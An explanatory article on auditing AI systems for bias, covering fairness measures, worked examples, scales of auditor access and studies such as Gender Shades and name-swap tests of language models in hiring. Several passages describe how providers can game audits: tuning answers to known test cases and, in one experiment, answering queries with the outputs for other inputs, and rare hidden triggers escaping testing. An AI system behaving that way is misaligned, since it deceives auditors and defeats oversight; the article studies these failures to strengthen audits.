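# Levels of transparency needed to audit AI systems for bias

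## What a bias audit measures and what it needs to know

A bias audit systematically tests whether an AI system treats or serves groups of people differently in a way that is unfair by a stated criterion. Auditors have tested software that screens job applicants, face recognition systems and criminal justice algorithms. The provider, which is the organisation that builds or operates the system, controls what the auditor sees. Auditors compare groups by protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex or age. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI auditing in the European Union, adds religion, socioeconomic status and combinations of attributes.

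In a bias audit, the criterion for unfairness matters as much as the measurement. A tool that looks for a disease of old age will flag more people of seventy than of thirty, and few would call that unfair. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes auditing as usually meaning checking a system against criteria set beforehand. In practice, this covers both experiments that hold other factors steady to see whether group membership changes a decision and examinations of an organisation's procedures and records, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which covers hiring and promotion software, defines a bias audit more narrowly as an "impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that must at least test for disparate impact, meaning a difference in outcomes between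 groups regardless of intent.

Researchers disagree about how much of a system an auditor has to see. Providers want to protect trade secrets, personal data and security, and auditors have limited money and expertise. Cen and Alur conclude that an auditor needs at least to be able to run inputs of their choice through the finished system and read the outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor with only that access will miss a good deal. Cen and Alur also think that outputs alone leave some questions open, such as what the developers intended, so the two positions are closer than they look. How much access an auditor needs depends largely on the question they are trying to answer.

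### Who does the auditing

An internal auditor works for the provider. A hired external auditor works for another organization, under a contract with the provider that typically sets the audit's scope. An independent auditor, such as a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit group, has no contract with the provider. Cen and Alur make the same distinctions but call independent auditors third-party auditors.

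Writers disagree about which auditors count as internal or external, which can mislead readers. *AI auditing* (2024) counts anyone with a contract as internal, including the "independent auditors" of the European Union's Digital Services Act. Under Cen and Alur's classification, New York's "independent auditor" is a hired external one. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) sets conditions for independence in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which excludes anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, anyone with an employment relationship with the employer or vendor during the audit, and anyone with a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. But in the department's own example, the employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives the auditor the data. Knowing who chose the auditor and the data therefore tells a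 reader of a published audit more than the word "independent" does.

More independent auditors tend to have less access. Internal auditors are best placed to get full access, but *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which proposes a framework for internal audits, acknowledges that they "necessarily share an organizational interest" with what they audit. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) adds that a focus on internal audits can leave out the concerns of the communities that the system affects. Hired external auditors have an incentive to keep the company as a client. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) lists remedies, many with counterparts in financial auditing, including a ban on selling other services to the audited company, legal liability for false assurance, and selection of the auditor by government. Independent auditors sometimes work without the provider's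 knowledge, and so have very little access. *AI auditing* notes that once they publish, they may face retaliation from the company and doubts about their methods. Those doubts are hard to answer when the provider holds the necessary data.

### What an auditor might see

Seven kinds of information come up again and again in arguments about access:

- outputs: the flags, scores, rankings or text that the system produces;
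- inputs: the scans, job applications or prompts that went in, whether the auditor wrote them or they come from real use;
- group membership: which people belong to which group under a protected attribute;
- the reference standard, also called ground truth: the record or judgement against which an output counts as correct or wrong, such as a doctor's diagnosis;
- internals: the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activity as it processes an input;
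- training data: the examples from which the model learned;
- development records: documents, code, data descriptions and internal test results that show how the provider made the system.

Published scales sort the kinds of access in various ways, and most of the argument concerns internals, training data and development records. Casper and colleagues, for instance, list code, documentation, data, deployment details and internal test results among the things a provider could hand over, but they do not list group membership or a reference standard separately. Auditors need group membership to compute any of the common fairness measures, and several of these measures also require a reference standard.

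### The measures

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives a given output:

selection rate = people in the group who receive the output ÷ people in the group whom the system assessed

Two comparisons follow from it. The parity gap subtracts and the impact ratio divides:

parity gap = one group's selection rate − the other group's selection rate

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group with the highest rate

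An auditor can work out all three from outputs and group membership. Totals are enough, so the provider does not have to release individual files.

DCWP illustrates the calculation with a tool that screens CVs. The tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), which gives women an impact ratio of 0.979. When the groups combine sex with race, the ratio for Native American or Alaska Native women is only 0.789, because the tool selects 7 of 17 of them (41.2%), compared with 52.2% of white men, the group with the highest rate. This group is so small that one more selection would have raised its ratio to about 0.90. The city lets an auditor leave a category out of the ratio calculation if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the auditor must explain why and still publish the category's size and rate.

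Some tools produce a score, and the employer chooses the cut-off. For these, the department instead uses a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In its example of a tool that scores "culture fit", 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. But an employer who interviews only the top 5% of applicants uses a much higher cut-off, and the ratio there could be better or worse.

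The best-known threshold for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines of 1978. According to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a rate above four-fifths that way. A smaller difference may still count as evidence of adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if special recruiting made the applicant pool unusual.

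The rule has been losing its legal standing in the United States. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the Justice Department, concluded that the guidelines that contain it adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against discrimination in employment. OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. In December SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported that the commission had approved a final rule rescinding them. Before that vote the National Law Review gave January 2027 as the projected effective date, and quoted the commission's view that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. These changes do not affect how the impact ratio is calculated. New York's rule defines the ratio in its own text, and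 auditors elsewhere can still use 0.80 as a conventional marker, as long as they do not present it as a legal safe harbour.

Selection rates take no account of whether an output was right. For that an auditor compares error rates, which bring in the reference standard. In a medical setting the two usual ones are:

true positive rate = people in the group with recorded disease whom the tool flags ÷ all people in the group with recorded disease

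false positive rate = people in the group without recorded disease whom the tool flags ÷ all people in the group without recorded disease

The gap in either rate is one group's figure minus the other's. To compute the gaps, the auditor needs outputs, group membership and the reference standard combined into four counts for each group: how many people had both a flag and a diagnosis, a flag only, a diagnosis only, and neither.

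None of these formulas requires internals, training data or development records. Those can help explain why a gap exists and whether it is likely to persist, but they are not needed to measure its size. The auditor also does not need the inputs if the provider supplies a trustworthy log of outputs from real use, but does need them to run new cases through the system.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a tool reads scans for 1,000 patients in each of two groups, A and B, and flags those it classifies as likely to have a disease. It flags 500 patients in A and 400 in B. Doctors diagnose the disease in 600 patients in A, 450 of whom the tool flagged, and in 480 patients in B, 360 of whom it flagged.

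| Measure | What the auditor needs | Group A | Group B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Outputs, group membership | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 400 of 1,000 = 40% | Parity gap 10 points; impact ratio 0.80 |
| True positive rate | Outputs, group membership, reference standard | 450 of 600 = 75% | 360 of 480 = 75% | No gap |
| False positive rate | Outputs, group membership, reference standard | 50 of 400 = 12.5% | 40 of 520 = 7.7% | Gap 4.8 points |

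US agencies wrote the four-fifths rule for employment, so it has no legal force over a scan reader, but the invented figures show how little it can decide. Flag rates of 50% and 40% give a ratio of exactly 0.80, which is right on the rule's threshold. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference, because with a thousand patients in each group, a 10-point gap is about four and a half times the standard error, the typical size of a gap that luck alone would produce. If each group had only ten patients, with five flagged in one and four in the other, the ratio would still be 0.80 but would be almost no evidence of a real difference.

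An auditor who sees only flags and group membership can establish that the gap is real, but not whether it is unfair. On the doctors' records, disease is more common in group A (60% against 48%), and the tool finds three-quarters of it in each group. The tool therefore passes a test of equal detection but fails a test of equal flag rates, because it flags group B less often. Someone worried about needless biopsies might object on behalf of group A instead, because its healthy patients get more false alarms. The impact ratio treats selection as a benefit, which it plainly is in hiring, but a medical flag can help a patient who is ill and burden one who is not.

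Suppose the flags stayed the same, but doctors had recorded the disease in 600 patients in each group, and the tool had again flagged 450 of those patients in A and 360 in B. It would then have found 75% of recorded disease in A and 60% in B, a 15-point gap. The flag rates, the parity gap and the impact ratio would not change, so an auditor with only those figures could not tell whether the tool detects disease equally well in both groups or misses far more of it in group B.

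Equal flag rates are also inconclusive. With the original diagnoses, a tool that flagged 450 patients in each group, 405 of them correctly, would have a parity gap of zero and an impact ratio of 1.00. But it would find 67.5% of recorded disease in group A and 84.4% in group B.

Separate totals for flags and diagnoses would not help much either. Group A had 500 flags and 600 diagnoses among 1,000 patients, so between 100 and 500 patients could have had both, and the true positive rate could be anywhere from 17% to 83%. The auditor has to know which flagged patients had a diagnosis, or at least how many did.

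Under the older EEOC employment guidelines, a procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory "unless justified", usually by a validity study, such as one showing that a test predicts job performance. Even then, the employer is supposed to look for an equally valid procedure with less impact. A low ratio therefore starts an inquiry whose outcome depends largely on evidence about whether the procedure's predictions are correct. New York City kept the ratio, but Cen and Alur observe that the city requires no assessment beyond its list of rates and ratios, none of which depends on whether the people selected could do the job.

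An audit that uses a reference standard can still miss bias. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can satisfy simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning. The 75% detection rate in both groups also covers only recorded disease. If doctors overlook the disease more often in group B, some of its sick patients are missing from the 480, and the true detection rates could differ even though the measured rates match.

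## Published scales of access and disclosure

In *Algorithm Auditing* (2022), Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven argue that access is a continuum, though writers on auditing often sort it into two extremes, black box and white box. They distinguish seven levels of access and give a fairness test for each. A longer version, *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024), describes what the auditor has at each level.

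### Seven levels, from checklist to white box

Applied to a hypothetical model that decides on loan applications, the levels work like this:

1. Process access. The auditor cannot run the model and relies on information about how the lender developed it. The fairness test is a checklist.
2. Model access, or black box. The auditor can send in made-up applications and read the decisions, but knows little about real applications beyond, perhaps, the names and ranges of the variables. The test is "adversarial fairness", a search for inputs that the model treats unfairly, such as two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.
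3. Input access. The auditor can run the model on the applications that the lender used to train and validate it, but does not know who repaid. The test is "bias in outcome", for example a comparison of approval rates between groups.
4. Outcome access, which the authors call grey box. The auditor also knows who repaid, and can test for "bias in opportunity" by comparing error rates.
5. Parameter control. The auditor can adjust the model's parameters without knowing what type of model it is or what objective it pursues. The test is the stability of the bias measures, meaning whether small adjustments make them swing.
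6. Learning goal. The auditor also knows the training objective and can refit the model, and so can measure how much accuracy the lender would give up to shrink a gap between groups. The model's family and components, such as its number of neurons, remain hidden.
7. White box. The auditor knows everything the developer knows, and can examine how the developer chose and built the model.

For bias in opportunity, the 2022 article suggests the average odds difference, which combines the gaps in the two error rates:

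average odds difference = (gap in true positive rate + gap in false positive rate) ÷ 2

The scan reader in the earlier worked example, whose error rates differed only in false positives, by 4.8 points, would score 2.4 points. The measure's serious weakness is that gaps in opposite directions cancel. A tool with a true positive rate 10 points higher for group A and a false positive rate 10 points lower scores zero, even though it serves group A better on both counts. An auditor with outcome access should therefore publish both gaps.

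Koshiyama and colleagues claim that audits become more accurate and richer as the level of access increases. Part of this is true by construction, since an auditor with white-box access can do everything an auditor with less access can. Whether the findings become more accurate is an empirical question, and neither version of the scale includes an experiment to test it. Koshiyama and colleagues also don't rate the detail of the auditor's feedback as rising at every level. They rate it "medium" for both model access and input access, and "high" for both parameter control and learning goal.

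Koshiyama and Kazim also co-founded Holistic AI, which sells auditing and assurance, and the scale lists external auditing as appropriate oversight at five of the seven levels. This gives them an interest in audits taking place, more than in any particular level of access, but it is still a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tests models built to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It simulates an auditor who checks one case at a time until the evidence shows whether the gap between men and women exceeds 5 points. On census data from California, one model had a 9.2-point gap in selection rates. An auditor who saw only the model's decisions needed 2,349 cases on average to reject it, while one who saw its logits, the raw numbers that the model turns into probabilities,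 needed 708.

The pattern did not hold for gaps in the true positive rate. The same model had a gap of 2 points, within the tolerance. The auditor with decisions accepted the model after 2,711 cases on average and the auditor with probabilities after 1,060, but the auditor with logits usually reached no verdict. On a second dataset, where the gaps were 7.5 and 8.2 points, all three kinds of auditor mostly reached no verdict. These comparisons are rough, because each average covers only 20 runs that varied widely, and the tests on probabilities and logits compare average scores rather than decisions. More access does not reliably improve an audit, though it need not make one worse, since an auditor who sees logits can ignore them and count decisions.

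### Boxes and objects

Casper and colleagues classify an auditor's access as black-, grey- or white-box, terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor designs inputs and analyses the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities the model assigns or the activity of some of its neurons. White-box access covers all the weights and internal activity and lets the auditor fine-tune the model (train it further). Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

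They put training data and development records in a separate category called "outside-the-box" access. Under their matching of auditing techniques to categories, an auditor with only white-box access cannot evaluate the training data or the developers' methods, and one with only outside-the-box access cannot run any test cases. Koshiyama and colleagues, by contrast, include the training data and the documents in white-box access.

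Cen and Alur sort access by the object that the auditor examines:

- the training data;
- the training procedure, which includes the type of model, the objective and the way developers tuned and checked it;
- the model "skeleton", meaning the architecture and the way the system's parts fit together, without the weights;
- the trained model.

An auditor can learn a lot without the trained model. Around 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. Its data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. Cen and Alur suggest that an early audit of the training procedure might have led the company to justify or drop that weighting. An auditor can also learn from a skeleton, for example, that a hiring system sorts applicants into job categories before different algorithms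 score them, and so know to check the sorting for bias as well as the scores.

Only the trained model shows an auditor how the released system behaves. Training data, procedures and skeletons are not enough because of model multiplicity, which means that developers can start from the same data, or the same procedure, and end up with models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Access to the trained model ranges from black-box queries, through the probabilities of each possible output, to the weights. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component.

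Authors use "white-box access" to mean quite different things. Cen and Alur use it for access to the weights, training procedure and source code, but typically not the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, includes the training data. Pitsiorlas and colleagues note that some people call access to logits "white-box", although it reveals no parameters.

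"Grey box" is used even less consistently. It can mean that the auditor sees some neurons (Casper and colleagues), the true outcomes for each case (Koshiyama and colleagues), or the logs and prompts of a company that runs someone else's model (*AI Forensics*). Casper and colleagues' usage has lasted, and *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adopts their black-, white- and outside-the-box categories. Even so, readers of an audit report can't tell what the auditor saw if the report only labels the access black, grey or white box.

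### Is black-box access enough?

Cen and Alur favour black-box access as the minimum because it yields evidence about the system itself. The auditor can test cases that have not yet arisen and reuse the test when the provider changes the model, without seeing most trade secrets. They think this access may be enough for some audits, and they doubt that New York City's law on hiring tools calls for more, since the law concerns outcomes and its measures are simple rates.

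Casper and colleagues object that a system accepts so many possible inputs that an auditor limited to testing inputs and outputs has to guess which ones matter. They add that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Such an auditor also cannot separate the model from any filters around it, and learns little about how to fix a fault. Casper and colleagues also note that Google, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, asserted that there would always be better methods than access to source code, and gave input and output testing as an example.

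Much of the disagreement comes down to whether the auditor wants to know an average or a worst case. Casper and colleagues observe that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. For an average, the assumption is modest: the auditor needs a fair sample of the people whom the system assesses. The standard error of an estimated parity gap is then

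√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people sampled. With the scan reader's rates of 50% and 40%, it is about 2.2 points with 1,000 people in each group, but 10 points with only 50. Knowing the weights does not change this formula.

Individual fairness, the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly, is a worst-case requirement. In Cen and Alur's version, the difference between the outputs for any two people may not exceed a fixed multiple of the difference between the people themselves. One violation is enough to show that a system fails this requirement, but an auditor who has tried a million pairs without finding one has not shown that the next pair will pass. Casper and colleagues are mostly concerned with failures that testing can miss in this way, including hidden triggers and dormant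 harmful abilities, so their argument is much stronger for rare failures than for selection rates.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested the dispute experimentally. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with parity gaps of different sizes, then had a simulated auditor, itself a neural network, estimate each gap on a scale from 0 to 1 using between 4 and 100 queries. Giving the auditor access to the classifier's hidden layers, rather than the predictions alone, reduced the auditor's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided that the auditor's network was moderately large.

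The paper's explanation is that a parity gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information. The result is convincing for that measure but is weaker evidence about real audits, because the classifiers were tiny, the data were synthetic, and the auditor knew the group behind every query. The task also involved no reference standard, so the experiment does not show how much access would help an auditor who is comparing error rates.

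Goyal and colleagues also tested an auditor whose provider cheats by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. They measured success on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only predictions stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it made. Logits added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Cen and Alur had written that the results of black-box AI audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, though they listed manipulation as a problem for future work. The guarantee holds only if the provider answers honestly, and access to the model's internals helped most with checking that.

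### What the two standards grade

The engineering association IEEE has published a technical standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001-2021. It covers robots and software such as chatbots and loan recommenders. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who worked on the standard, describe the draft in *IEEE P7001*. The draft grades transparency from 0 (none) to 5, separately for five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each level is a requirement that an assessor can mark as present or absent.

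For users of a robot, level 1 is a manual, level 2 is an interactive simulation, and level 3 is a function that answers the question "why did you just do that?" For accident investigators, level 2 is a time-stamped log of what the robot sensed and did, and level 4 adds the reasons for its main decisions. Each level for investigators includes the ones below it, but a manufacturer can offer users the simulation without the manual.

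A product can have different levels for different audiences. In a hypothetical example, a hospital cleaning robot must reach level 2 for users and the public, level 3 for certifiers and accident investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for one audience, so Winfield and colleagues warn that stating only that a system complies would be misleading.

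Bias auditors are not one of the five audiences, and none of the levels that Winfield and colleagues describe requires selection rates or error rates by group, so a provider could reach a high level without anyone having compared groups. The levels for certifiers come closest to covering what a bias auditor needs. At the lowest, certifiers see documents on how the manufacturer tested the system. Higher levels may require source code, the materials needed to repeat the tests, and details of where the training data came from and what it contains.

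The international standard ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), groups possible disclosures under four headings: the system's social and environmental context, the system as a whole, the models inside it, and the datasets. These headings are levels of description, and the standard does not rank disclosure at one level above disclosure at another. Entries that matter to a bias auditor include recommended and precluded uses, data from live use, access to internal elements, and biases and limitations in the data.

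The taxonomy gives auditors and providers a shared vocabulary, but it does not entitle an auditor to anything. ISO/IEC accept that some disclosures, such as proprietary source code, will be inappropriate, and let an organisation weigh costs and benefits when deciding how much transparency is needed in its own case. Two providers could therefore follow the standard faithfully and disclose very different amounts.

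The table matches the scales to the kinds of information that an auditor might want. Numbers in brackets are levels on the scale concerned.

| Information | Koshiyama and colleagues | Casper and colleagues | Cen and Alur | IEEE 7001 (draft) | ISO/IEC 12792 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Model access (2) | Black-box | Trained model: queries | Not graded | System: describes inputs, outputs and interface |
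| Probabilities behind the outputs | No separate level | Grey-box | Trained model: probabilities | Not graded | No separate heading |
| Group membership | No separate level | No separate category | Part of the input | Not graded | No separate heading |
| Reference standard | Outcome access (4) | No separate category | No separate category | Not graded | No separate heading |
| Weights and internal activity | Parameter control (5), white box (7) | Grey-box in part, white-box in full | Trained model: weights | Investigators (4): reasons for decisions | System: access to internal elements |
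| Training data | Inputs (3), outcomes (4) | Outside-the-box | Training data | Certifiers, higher levels | Datasets |
| Development records | Checklists (1), objective (6), documents (7) | Outside-the-box | Training procedure, skeleton | Certifiers, lawyers | System and models |
| Logs from live use | No separate level | Outside-the-box | No separate category | Investigators (2 and above) | System: production data, logging |

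### Whether access forms one ladder

Koshiyama and colleagues define seven levels of access, each including everything in the levels below it. In practice, auditors often get access at one level without getting everything below it.

A hospital that has bought a tool for reading medical scans may hold the tool's flags, its patients' ages and sexes, and the doctors' diagnoses. It can calculate selection rates and error rates from these records without access to the model's weights. An outside auditor may instead have the weights but no records of the model's use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of models whose details companies have at least partly made public. An auditor who downloads a model's weights can examine its internal activity and retrain it, but cannot learn from them whom a bank or clinic uses the model on, which groups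 those people belong to, or whether the outputs were right. The auditor would have to find or build a labelled test set, and its results might not match those for the model's real users.

The hospital and the downloader each hold something that the other lacks, so neither ranks higher. Experiments by Pitsiorlas and colleagues show how much this difference can matter. The researchers trained one model to select men and women at nearly equal rates. Its selection rates differed by 0.4 points, but its true positive rates differed by 32.3 points. An auditor with all of the model's weights but no record of people's true incomes could have confirmed the gap in selection rates but could not have measured the gap in true positive rates.

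New York's law also fits the seven levels badly. Koshiyama and colleagues place it at outcome access in their 2024 version, where an auditor can run the model and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. But the law requires a comparison of selection rates, which by their own definitions belongs at the lower level of input access. Even that level requires access to both the model and its inputs, whereas an auditor can compare selection rates using data supplied by the vendor, without access to the model.

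The most awkward omission is group membership. The seven levels have symbols for the model, its inputs, the true outcomes, the parameters and the objective, but none for the groups. This matters because providers often leave group membership out of the inputs, although Cen and Alur's formulas and the simulations of Goyal and colleagues include it there. In the 2024 version's example of a mortgage model, the authors compare results by applicants' declared sex, which was not an input to the model. If a lender never recorded its applicants' sex, it could give an auditor access to everything it has and the auditor still couldn't compare results for men and women.

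*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* observes that a provider's internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests.

Some levels of access can be ranked. An auditor with the weights can work out the probabilities, and can usually work out the outputs from those. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) grades disclosure of training data in a similar way. *Access Denied* (2025) compares three kinds of access to data about the people a system assesses, and US federal buyers have two thresholds for what vendors disclose. Several short scales describe an auditor's access better than one long scale. With them, an audit report could state separately what the auditor saw of the model, the training data, the people assessed and the true outcomes.

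Separate scales also give auditors and providers more to bargain over. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a provider unwilling to open up its model could offer more data or computing power instead. Extra queries in place of access to the weights would suit an auditor measuring selection rates, but not one who suspects that the provider is falsifying the model's answers.

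## Inferring bias from outputs alone

An auditor with black-box access can test a system for bias in four steps:

1. Choose the inputs. The auditor either writes pairs that differ only in a cue to group membership, such as a name, or collects a test set of real cases from each group.
2. Query the system with every input under the same settings.
3. Compare the groups by selection rate or, if the auditor knows the correct answers, by error rate.
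4. Test whether the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce, or larger than the audit's criterion allows.

Pairs show whether the cue itself changes the output, while results on a test set also reflect everything else that differs between the groups. For example, a hiring tool that penalises career breaks could treat two copies of a CV identically when one is presented as a man's and the other as a woman's, but still select fewer women if female applicants are more likely than male applicants to have taken breaks.

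### A test set built by the auditor

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known audit with a purpose-built test set. In 2017, it tested three commercial products that classify a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru found existing collections of labelled faces unsuitable because lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one and 86% of another. They instead gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Three annotators labelled each person's gender, based on names, titles and appearance, and skin type, based on a six-point scale that dermatologists use. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. These labels gave the auditors both group membership and a reference standard without help from the companies.

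| Share misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Overall accuracy, between 87.9% and 93.7%, gave little hint of this. Chance is not a plausible explanation either. The test set included about 270 darker-skinned women, which puts the margin of error on IBM's 34.7% at under 6 points. (The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which is the share of a given label that is correct. But its group sizes and other figures fit together only if the error rate is the share of each group misclassified, as in the table.)

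Picture quality was a more serious alternative explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. So Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed the South African portraits separately, which were of comparable resolution and showed a wide range of skin types. The products still misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of darker-skinned women there, and no more than 5.7% of any other group. Picture quality is thus unlikely to be the main cause, but these results don't show what is. The companies did not disclose their training data, so the researchers could only suggest that it contained too few faces with certain features or styles of dress and grooming.

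### Inputs that differ only in a name

Paired testing comes from labour economics, where researchers send employers fictitious applications that match in everything but the name. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, applicants with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than applicants with distinctively Black names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this method to test 14 language models. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

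Only the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers contribute to the gap. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the White candidate alone got a "yes" in 953 pairs and the Black candidate alone in 443:

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If the names made no difference, the disagreements would split roughly evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

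(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The four pairs for one job are not independent, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings and got a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Pairing accounts for much of this precision. With two unrelated samples of the same size, and about half the candidates getting a "yes", the margin of error would have been roughly 0.9 points instead of 0.3.

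Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, one by 5.80 points. The paper describes a reversal between generations of models, but only one model represents the older generation.

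A small gap can also hide a large number of changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), though its net gap was only 3 points. Some of those changes may be reactions to particular names rather than to race. An auditor could estimate how many by adding pairs in which both names belong to the same group.

An audit's findings also depend on which output it measures and which cues it varies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, first in the role of an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior one. The male version of a CV got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the male versions also contained adjectives such as "decisive" where the female versions had ones such as "empathetic". A follow-up with 300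 CVs and four models varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations, whereas a man's name, title and pronouns did so in only four. Without the follow-up, a reader might have attributed the whole gap to the applicant's apparent gender.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four cues to a user's race: names, dialect, earlier conversations and an explicit statement. The study used 14.8 million prompts to request medical, salary and legal advice from three models. Different lists of names for the same group shifted the answers almost identically (a correlation of about 0.99), but the shifts caused by dialect correlated with those caused by the other cues at only about 0.49. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues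 suggested an advantage for Black users and others a disadvantage. A name-swapping audit is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats someone who writes in African American English and never gives a name.

### The audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor begins with a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and abandons it only if the evidence is strong enough. For selection rates, the system complies if

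|group 1's selection rate − group 2's selection rate| − tolerance ≤ 0

where the tolerance is the largest gap that the criterion allows. The auditor also needs evidence, a rule for turning the evidence into a verdict, and a limit on how often the rule may condemn a compliant system, commonly 5%. Last come assumptions about how the evidence arose, for example that the inputs are a random sample of applicants. Without such assumptions, nobody can calculate how often the rule will be wrong.

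If an audit starts from the presumption that a system complies, finding no violation does not show that the system is fair, because a small or badly designed audit will find no violation in almost any system. Cen and Alur point out that a statistical test can reject the null hypothesis but can never confirm it. They see this as a problem for New York City's rules on hiring tools, which require enough data for a "statistically significant" audit without naming the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the tool complies, and it does comply, no amount of data will reliably produce a significant result.

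The auditor can also reverse the presumption, so that the system fails unless the evidence shows that the gap is within the tolerance. The provider then needs to supply enough data to clear itself, whereas under a presumption of compliance it gains by handing over as little as possible. Which presumption applies depends partly on where the law places the burden of proof.

Auditors also differ in which mistake they most want to avoid. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) separates certifying a violation, where the main aim is to avoid false accusations, from screening, where it is to avoid missing real violations. A regulator about to impose a fine would want a certification test, while a hospital deciding which tools to investigate further would want a screening test.

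### How many cases an audit needs

The scan reader's flag rates of 50% and 40% differ by 10 points. With 1,000 patients in each group, that gap has a standard error of about 2.2 points and a 95% margin of about 4.3 points (1.96 standard errors), so the data are compatible with a true gap of 5.7 to 14.3 points. With 100 patients in each group, the margin is about 13.7 points and the range is −3.7 to 23.7 points.

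Suppose the tolerance is 5 points. The larger sample shows a violation, since its whole range is above 5. The smaller sample of 200 patients is inconclusive, so the tool would pass only if it were presumed compliant.

An auditor can work out in advance how many cases to collect. The necessary quantity is power, the probability that the test will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists. With equal groups, the formula in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) becomes

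number per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (expected gap − tolerance)²

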